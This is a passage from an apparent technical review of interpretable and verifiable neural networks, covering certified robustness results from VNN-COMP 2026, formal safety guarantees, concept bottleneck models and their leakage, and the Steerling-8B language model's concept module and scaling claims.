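| Mixed loss, VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The last row uses the same mixed loss as the third, so better tuning appears to have achieved at least as much as the newer methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They searched systematically for good settings and found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly and that recent progress was much smaller than it had seemed, especially for larger ε. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed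 from what interval training alone achieves. SortNet, a specialized design without ReLUs, does better there, at 40.4%.

The fairest comparison with ordinary training would use the same architecture. The closest figure is the 89.9% clean accuracy of a network that Melis and colleagues trained to match a teacher on clean images only. The best certified networks in the table score about 6 points lower at ε = 2/255 and about 33 points lower at 8/255. Larger ordinary classifiers exceed 95%, so a developer who could use one would give up more accuracy by choosing a certified network. Kaulen and colleagues write that certified networks generally perform "far worse on clean data" than conventional ones.

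A compute multiple would not describe this loss of accuracy well, because developers usually recover accuracy by making a network bigger, and a bigger network is harder to prove robust. At ε = 2/255, the competition's wider version of the same network had a higher clean accuracy (85.4%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The solver ran out of time on 14% of the images, compared with 7% for the narrower network, so the wider network may still be the more robust of the two.

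### How large a network solvers can handle

The largest network at VNN-COMP 2026 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. But some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer ReLUs undecided than a change to the whole image.

Transformers are much harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together and passes them through smooth functions, so fixing each ReLU as on or off no longer makes the problem linear. The competition's two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their clean accuracies were about 60%. With ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported success on all 200, but the benchmark's organizers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely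 to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Solvers, like other programs, have bugs, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

A language model with eight billion parameters is more than 100,000 times the size of those transformers. Better software will close some of that gap, and it has become easier to write. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the code for vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, in two months. But even with faster solvers, someone would still have to specify what to prove.

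### Stating the property

Verification works well when engineers can write down what they want. One set of networks in the competition advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft, and about 13,000 parameters. The designers stated ten properties describing what advice the networks should give for certain inputs. Three tools settled all 186 resulting problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days.

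For photographs, ε is a convenient substitute for "looks the same to a person". It leaves out most of what changes between real photographs, such as lighting and viewpoint. One benchmark covers camera movement, but its examples allow shifts of only a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of only 0.00025 degrees.

Text has no obvious equivalent of ε. Replacing one word with a synonym may preserve a sentence's meaning, while adding "not" reverses it. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, uses a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Its designers generate variations of a sentence that should keep its meaning, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use the solver to try to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model. A new paraphrase may also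 fall outside the box, and points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Developers want to establish much broader properties of a language model, such as that it will not deceive its users, but nobody has a formula for that. A trained network also has no reference design, which a chip's tester would use to check results, so a solver has no other source for a definition of the property.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) nevertheless sets out a programme for formal guarantees covering AI systems in general. It requires three components. A world model describes the system's environment mathematically, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave things out, as long as it covers every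 effect relevant to the specification. Such a guarantee would matter most where a single failure missed in testing would be disastrous. The definition also doesn't require a proof about individual neurons, so a verifier might check a system's proposed actions and avoid the problem of size.

The main objection is that any mistake in the world model or the specification carries over into the proof. A certified classifier can still fail in fog if its specification covers only small changes to pixels. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to predict how they respond to what they read, and the specification would have to define harm. Collision avoidance and many other control tasks with a few measurable inputs need neither, so formal guarantees are a realistic aim there. For general-purpose language models, the hardest part is deciding exactly what to prove,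 and that work has barely begun.

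## Concept bottleneck models in image recognition

Designers of a concept bottleneck model choose properties that a person would recognize, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and make the network predict these before it gives an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard form. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate, and people came to assume that using readable concepts reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether that was still true.

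### From image to concepts to label

The network has two parts. The concept predictor takes an image x and produces a score for each concept. The label predictor sees only these scores:

x → concept scores → label

The concept scores form a bottleneck layer because the label predictor receives no other information about the image. A developer can easily convert an ordinary image network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a term to the training loss that penalizes mismatches between each neuron's output and its concept label. Every training image then needs concept labels as well as a final label, but new images need no labels.

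Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The second contains 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network graded for arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** The concept predictor learns from images and true concepts, while the label predictor learns separately from true concepts and labels. The two parts meet only after training.
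- **Sequential:** The concept predictor learns first. The label predictor then learns from its scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** Both parts learn together and minimize a single loss:

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The weight λ sets how much training favors concept accuracy over label accuracy. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning. When λ is very high, the method approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can distort the concept scores if doing so lowers the label loss by more than it raises the weighted concept loss. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data, which gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

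### What the bottleneck cost

The bird column shows the share of wrong answers, and the knee column shows the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades.

| Network | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary, also trained to predict concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
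| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On the knee task, every bottleneck model did at least as well as the ordinary network. On the bird task, the joint bottleneck lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other two lost more than 6. The network in the second row is arguably the fairer comparison, because it also learned from the concept labels but could bypass the concepts when predicting the species. Compared with that network, the joint bottleneck lost 3.7 points on the bird task and nothing on the knee task.

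The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade in the first place. The sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear case with d input dimensions and k concepts, trained on a very large number of examples. Compared with an ordinary model, the independent bottleneck's error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

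(k/d × label noise + concept noise) / (label noise + concept noise)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, this comes to 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. A few low-noise concepts can therefore make learning easier.

Concept bottlenecks can also make a network more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network, which had relied on the backgrounds, got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

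### Correcting the concepts

If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can overwrite the bone spur score, and the label predictor recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a program that replaced the network's scores with the labels in the dataset. The program chose the order of corrections using separate images. Correcting two of the ten knee findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

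The bird task needed more corrections than the knee task. The program corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. It had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, since real people make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike. The knee results also don't show how well a doctor and the network would do together.

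The independent bottleneck gained the most from a full set of corrections, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. Developers therefore had to choose between accuracy with corrections and accuracy without them. One joint knee network, with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, got slightly worse when the program corrected its concepts. Its scores matched the true findings less closely than those of the network with λ = 1.

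### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example with two concepts, "fur" and "tail", which cannot separate cats from dogs because both animals have both. Suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. Both concepts are right for every animal, but the label predictor can still tell cats from dogs by checking which score is higher. Someone reading the scores would see nothing odd. If that person corrected "fur" to exactly 1, the hidden signal would disappear and the label predictor might classify a dog as a cat.

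Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong leakage in the knee task. They trained joint bottlenecks with only one of the ten findings, which should have made them much less accurate. The error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the finding, compared with 0.42 for all ten. A predictor given the true value of the single finding had errors from 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint networks were clearly passing other information about the grade through the neuron labelled with that finding.

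Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The label predictor still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The concept predictor had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so it couldn't have learned to encode them in its scores. But a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4", and that distance also differs between the other digits.

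*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that measure, the digit network leaked 19 percentage points. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the concept loss, which rewards a neuron for containing its concept but does not penalize it for containing more. In principle, one neuron could encode the whole image and still satisfy this loss.

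### Hard concepts

The obvious remedy is to let only yes-or-no answers through. In a hard bottleneck, the label predictor learns from true concepts and never sees a score such as 0.98. To classify an image, Havasi and colleagues' network draws 200 sets of yes-or-no answers according to the concept probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. They also built a version that predicts the concepts one after another, taking earlier answers into account, so that it can learn that some attributes never occur together. The bird results were:

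| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, with scores, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint, with scores, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% figure exaggerates how bad the descriptions are, because one mistake among 112 concepts counts as a failure. In Koh and colleagues' joint network, the average error per concept was 3.1%, or three to four wrong attributes per bird. Even so, a network that names the species correctly four times in five but almost never gets the whole description right can't be relying on the description alone.

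Using hard concepts lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and predicting them one after another recovered most of that loss. The network that did this came within a point of the 82.5% accuracy of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. However, going by Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, it took about five times as long to train as a joint bottleneck with scores.

It may also be less readable than it looks. Koh and colleagues, and later Havasi and colleagues, set the bird attributes for each species by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. Because each species therefore has one fixed description, a network could identify the species first and then output the matching attributes. The near-identical figures of 81.4% and 81.7% would fit that explanation. Margeloiu and colleagues found something similar in earlier bottlenecks,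 where maps of the pixels that affected the "leg colour" score did not highlight the leg, although the researchers caution that such maps may not suit these networks.

Restricting concepts to hard yes-or-no answers doesn't guarantee that leakage stops, either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, could together capture a surprising amount of information about an image. Almudévar and colleagues keep numerical scores but add a penalty that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This reduces how much extra information the scores can carry, but it can't supply information that the list of concepts leaves out.

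### Adding an unnamed channel

When important concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck loses a lot of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A network with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed neurons, which could carry any other useful information, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the named concepts about equally well.

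Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel could make corrections useless, because the network might infer the same concept again through the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that trains the network to give the right label after a program has corrected every concept. Corrections then worked even with 500 unnamed neurons. The network also relied on the named concepts in much the same way as the strict network. For a typical species, the two shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss.

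Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers some leakage benign and sees no reason to prefer the strict network, since an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation in either case. But the difference is important for someone inspecting the network, because the strict network's concept scores determine its answer, even though it may be wrong more often. With the unnamed channel, the extra 26 points come from neurons that nobody can read, and those neurons could also carry a bad reason for a decision.

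Corrections are also less safe than the results for full correction suggest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that a busy expert will check only a few concepts. They trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and an unnamed channel, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 made the average loss worse. Training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss fixed that, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

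A correction changes one score but not the unnamed channel, so the label predictor may receive a combination that was absent from training. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every correction that raises the loss. This cut the share of correction orders with a harmful step to 51.4% and reduced the average size of the worst steps from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. They also proved that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage do not rule out harmful corrections of any size.

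A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept as a vector, which has more room for extra information, scored 0.098. The design with the lowest score, 0.002, leaks little because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

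### What the labels cost

The bird dataset has one species label and 312 attribute annotations for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million annotations in total. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. The workers often disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so their annotations were combined by majority vote. This left 112 usable attributes for each of 200 species, or 22,400 labels, most of which someone could have taken directly from a good field guide.

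Each medical image needs its own concept labels, because two patients with the same grade can have different findings. Koh and colleagues used ten findings for every knee X-ray, or about 364,000 values, but filled in many as zero for patients whom radiologists had never assessed in detail. For most findings, each radiologist label came from a single reader. Cheaper staff can do some of the labeling. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which a non-expert could label some concepts, a nurse or physician others, and only a radiologist the rest.

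The extra labels can be worth collecting when images are scarce. In the knee X-ray task, a quarter of the data was enough, so roughly 6,300 X-rays with 63,000 findings could replace 25,000 X-rays with grades alone. If a doctor has to look at each image anyway, noting ten findings may well be cheaper than recruiting three more patients.

### Concepts named by a language model

Several newer methods need no human concept labels. A language model receives the class names and lists visual features that might distinguish them. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, then scores how well each feature matches each image. The network learns to reproduce these scores.

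Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that some popular versions have no working bottleneck. They multiply the image features h by one matrix to get concept scores, and then by another to get label scores:

label scores = B × (A × h) = (B × A) × h

Two matrix multiplications in a row amount to a single one, so with enough concepts the second can undo the first. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and the networks still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With sensible names attached, an explanation from such a network would look as convincing as a genuine one.

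Inserting a ReLU into the concept predictor prevents the two matrices from merging. With the ReLU in place, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to around 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so a good deal of information must still be passing through concepts whose names don't describe it.

The accuracy gap now depends heavily on the network that supplies the image features. Tapli and colleagues trained a bottleneck to imitate the outputs of a simple classifier that used the same features, then compared the accuracy of the two. With features from ResNet-50, an older image network, the bottleneck reached 85.5% on ImageNet100 and the classifier reached 91.3%. Using a different vision-language model raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 90.1%. With the strongest image network they tried, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the classifier 96.6%. The gap was much larger on Places365,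 a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, where the ResNet-50 bottleneck reached 35.4% and the classifier 47.3%.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Standard Interpretable Model* and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their evidence that an interpretable model can match an opaque one comes from language models, where Steerling-8B also uses a concept bottleneck. In vision, the small accuracy gap on ImageNet100 only partly supports their claim, because Tapli and colleagues have not yet established how much their best networks leak. Automatic naming of concepts also works only for subjects that a vision-language model already handles well, which Espinosa Zarlenga notes rules out many specialized tasks.

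## Steerling-8B: a concept bottleneck in a language model

About a hundred attributes describe much of what separates the 200 species a bird classifier chooses between. A language model needs a far longer list of concepts, because it chooses between roughly 100,000 tokens in text on any subject. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, claim that the bottleneck reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same as the model gets larger.

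### Labelling the training text

To build a list of concepts, the team first sampled 6.6 million documents and divided them into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. An existing language model wrote short tags for every chunk, such as "climate change adaptation", and produced about 14 million different ones. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model had scored as incoherent. After naming the rest and merging near-duplicates, it had 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, but about 80 describe tone.

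A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to assign these concepts and then labelled the roughly 11 billion chunks of training text. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the labelling took about 2% as much computation as training Steerling.

The labels fit the text only loosely. A language model rated the labelling model's choices on chunks it had not seen, and the average was 2.94, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is barely present and 3 that it is moderately present. People rated the names of the concepts in a separate test. Eight annotators saw the words most typical of a concept and rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. They gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. The test covered only 34 concepts and did not measure how Steerling uses them.

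### How the concept module works

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts often extend over several words. The concept module does not depend on diffusion, and the team also tested the module in ordinary next-token models.

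The text passes through 32 standard transformer layers. For each position, the last layer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the hidden state goes straight to the output layer, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a token's vector, number by number, and adds up the results to get the token's score. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

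Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer and the output layer. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known part + discovered part + residual

For each of the 33,732 labelled concepts, the module calculates an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by that concept's vector. The known part is the sum of these products. The discovered part works the same way, with 101,196 further concepts that have no names in advance. The residual is whatever remains. For each token, the finished model includes only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones in these sums, so an inspector has at most 160 concepts to look at.

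The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each concept's effect on a score can be calculated separately. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula:

contribution = concept's activation × (concept's vector · token's vector)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

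Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096. The hidden state is (1.1, 0.6) and the token "verdict" has the vector (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.8. The module breaks this down as follows:

| Part | Activation | Vector | Vector · (2, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "criminal trials" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Known: "sports reporting" | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | −0.1 |
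| A discovered concept | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Residual | – | (0.15, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 2.8 |

Setting "criminal trials" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged lowers the score by exactly 2.0, to 0.8. The change in probability is harder to work out because it also depends on how the scores of all the other tokens change.

The sum would be exact even with random vectors and random activations, because the residual would make up the difference. The sum is therefore informative only if the concepts match their names and the residual is small, and the team relied on training to achieve both.

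### Training the module

Madsen and colleagues added three losses to the usual language loss. The concept loss trains the activations to match the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't identify which tokens express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave out. The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the known ones contain.

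Two further measures push the model to use the concepts. During training, the team randomly set parts of the residual to zero, so the output layer couldn't always rely on it. They also replaced the predicted known concepts with the correct labels, always at first and about half the time later. This limits leakage, since a correct label can't carry hidden extra information. The team phased out these replacements over the last 150 billion tokens of training, because no labels are available when people use the model.

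### The evidence that the cost stays fixed

Ismail and colleagues had already called the penalty a "fixed tax" in December 2025. They trained next-token and diffusion models in three sizes, with and without the module, and each pair had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks.

The study by Madsen and colleagues is more thorough. For each of the two types of model, with and without the module, they chose four compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. They included the module's computation in the budget, which makes the comparison fair. They then fitted curves to the best losses. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

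| Models | Exponent of loss against compute | Floor of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, without module | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, without module | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The gap in loss between models with and without the module changes with scale, because their exponents differ by what Madsen and colleagues describe as a small, fixed offset. Taken literally, the next-token figures imply that the loss of models with the module falls by about 7% relative to that of ordinary models with every thousandfold increase in compute, and would eventually become lower.

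The team doesn't believe this either. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one. This holds back the small models and makes the curve look too steep. The lower floors suggest the same problem. A concept module can't make text more predictable, so they probably come from the fit.

This explanation also weakens the case for a fixed capability penalty. If the penalty on small models fades as models grow, it could hide another that slowly rises. The runs also cover a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude of compute" that Madsen and colleagues describe. The largest target budget was 17 times the smallest for models without the module and 31 times for models with it, and the two ranges overlap by only about a factor of ten. There is no sign of a growing penalty within that overlap, but training Steerling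 took about 760 times as much compute as the largest budget for models without the module. The team also doesn't express the offset as a compute multiple, so it is hard to say how small it is.

The curves for diffusion models with the module predicted that Steerling would reach a loss of 2.61, and it reached 2.72. A simpler fit without a floor had predicted 2.25, so including the floor clearly improved the prediction. The remaining 4% gap equals about a doubling of compute by the rough conversion in the opening section, though some of it may come from differences in the training text. Because this test compares Steerling with smaller models that also have the module, it shows that developers can roughly forecast the loss of such a model, but not how much the module raises that loss.

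### The module's size

The module's 4% share of Steerling's parameters consists mostly of two lists that each hold one vector for every known concept:

2 × 33,732 × 4,096 ≈ 276 million

Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. This holds if the number of concepts stays fixed, because the rest of the model grows faster than the length of its vectors. But they also hope to use millions of concepts. At Steerling's size, one million known concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Compression could greatly reduce this number. The team already compresses the discovered concepts, which makes the residual somewhat larger.

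### Benchmarks without a twin

The table compares Steerling with other base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing would score 25%, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
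| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues estimate that the six other models took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train as Steerling. Steerling's average score is about six points below their mean and almost 16 points below OLMo 2's. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for LLaMA3 and 54.7 for LLaDA, the other diffusion model.

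These results show that a model with a concept module can be useful. They are weak evidence of how much the module reduces capability, because the models also differ in their training text, methods and, in most cases, basic type. The reduction could be larger than it looks if Steerling had better training text than the older models, or smaller if other choices lowered its performance.

Some other training choices certainly lowered Steerling's scores. During the first 1.2 trillion tokens, the training program hid more and more of the text until the model could see little of it, and the MMLU score fell to 29.8. The text also contained little mathematics, and the GSM8K score was only 14.0. The team corrected both mistakes in the last 150 billion tokens, which raised MMLU by 17 points and GSM8K by 30. Training choices can evidently change these scores by more than the entire gap that people might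 attribute to the module.

A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with a model of the same size, trained on the same text in the same way but without the module. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. The first 1.2 trillion tokens of Steerling's training took 320 chips about three weeks, so training a second model would be expensive for a small company, though a large one could easily afford it. Without that comparison, the claim that the module causes a fixed loss in capability is a plausible extrapolation from much smaller models.

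### Only the last step is exposed

The module shows how concepts affect the final scores, but not how the 32 layers before it computed those concepts. Suppose the model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia. The module might attribute the answer to "Australian geography" and "national capitals", but both concepts would probably raise the score of "Sydney" too, and neither would explain how the model found the right city. For a calculation or a plan, nearly all the interesting computation would take place in layers as opaque as those of any other model.

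Madsen and colleagues reply that their definition covers only specified questions, such as which prompt words influenced the output. To measure that influence, they gradually change a prompt token's vector from the mask to the real token and add up how strongly the score responds. Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to a concept's activation to link prompt words to concepts and concepts to the output.

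The mask is a better starting point than the blank or random inputs researchers often use, because Steerling was trained to treat a mask as missing information. But training covered only the two ends of the path, not the blends between them. Even a perfect result would identify which words mattered without explaining how the model used them.

The opaque layers also affect editing. To make Steerling write about a concept, the team adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several earlier layers, rather than just raising its activation in the final sum. The effect then passes through the rest of the transformer, so the team can't predict the outcome from the exact sum. At first, roughly a third of the concepts in a test never became active, however strongly the team added them.

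Extra training on text with token-by-token labels improved this, and the method then scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on an earlier version of the model, so the method offers little advantage for this purpose. It may be more useful for suppressing concepts a user is trying to bring up.

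### What the concepts account for

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of Steerling's predictions. They total the contributions of the known part, the discovered part and the residual to a score, take the absolute value of each total, and calculate the share from the first two. In the "verdict" example, the three values are 1.9, 0.7 and 0.2, so the share is 2.6/2.8, or 93%.

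Because the measure ignores minus signs, it can overstate the concepts' share of a score. If the known part contributes 5, the discovered part −4 and the residual 1, the score is 2. The residual supplies half of that, but the concepts' measured share is (5 + 4) / (5 + 4 + 1), or 90%.

The 0.88 also includes the discovered concepts, which nobody defined in advance. The reconstruction loss adjusts only these concepts, not the transformer, so they are learned much like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. They therefore still need post-hoc interpretation.

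A deeper problem is that no information has to pass through the concepts. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. When people use the model, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would have received without the module. If the module assigned the wrong concepts and recalculated the residual, the model would write the same text with a different explanation.

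A concept's activation could therefore label the text correctly without affecting the model's output. The concept loss rewards an activation for matching another model's label for the text. Steerling could learn to recognize that a passage is about criminal trials but predict the next word from other information.

The training measures described above are the team's main answer, since they force the output layer to use the concepts at least some of the time. Madsen and colleagues also checked which tokens each concept's vector promotes most. A language model rated how well these tokens fitted the concept's name, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5. The average was already 3.73 before the extra training for steering, when no loss had directly required such a match. This is good evidence that the vectors usually correspond roughly to their concepts' names. But the activations could still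 carry other information, and none of the team's four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage.

Removing the residual would settle much of this, but the team's results are mixed. Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual from the start, it found a "large, persistent capability penalty". Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was about 31% instead of 36%, so the team kept the residual. Ismail and colleagues had described a module with no residual in their account of the "fixed tax", so it is unclear how far their early result applies to the strict design.

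### Whether larger models are easier to inspect

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that such models become easier to interpret as they grow, contrary to the common expectation that larger models are harder to understand. In the scaling runs, larger models recognized concepts more accurately and separated the known and discovered parts more cleanly. More training text brought the concepts' vectors closer to their names.

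The post adds that Steerling landed close to the forecasts on three of four measures and did better than predicted on the fourth, the separation of known and discovered concepts. The fourth result depends on which forecast is used. Steerling scored 1.55, where lower is better, and a curve based on compute alone had predicted 2.16. But the fuller curve, which treats parameters and text separately and fits the smaller models better, had predicted 0.62, so by that forecast Steerling did much worse than expected. Its score worsened to 2.86 after training to follow instructions. The measures also concern only the module, so improving them doesn't make the transformer any easier to understand.

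### A stricter standard

Barbiero and colleagues set three conditions for a model that a person with limited time can interpret. The model's concepts must mean what the person takes them to mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the person can follow. These conditions offer a way to judge the design from outside the company, though not an entirely independent one, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for comments on their report.

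Steerling does fairly well on the third condition, because adding up 160 numbers is tedious but simple. It meets the first only in part, since most of its concepts have no agreed meaning. The second condition is the hardest, because it requires that any change to the hidden state that leaves every concept unchanged also leaves the output unchanged. Steerling has far more concepts than the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so almost any change will slightly affect some concept, and the model could pass this test without being readable. If only the 160 concepts in use count, the hidden state can change in thousands of directions without affecting them, and the residual carries those changes to the output.

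Barbiero and colleagues compared small language models with opaque equivalents, and their result supports the view that an inspectable output stage need not reduce capability much. Steerling lacks such a comparison at full size, and the small-model result can't rule out a larger reduction at eight billion parameters. The simplest way for Steerling to meet the second condition would be to drop the residual, but the team's experiment at 1.5 billion parameters suggests that this would noticeably reduce capability.

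## Transformers in which few neurons are active at once

Steerling-8B's concepts describe only the last step of the model's computation, and its developers had to write a long list of them before training. Activation sparsity, in which only a few neurons or features are active on any one input, can make every layer easier to read without such a list. A neuron that is active on one token in a thousand can have fewer unrelated meanings, and an inspector studying a single token has fewer active parts to examine. But giving up superposition should either lower capability or require a much larger network.

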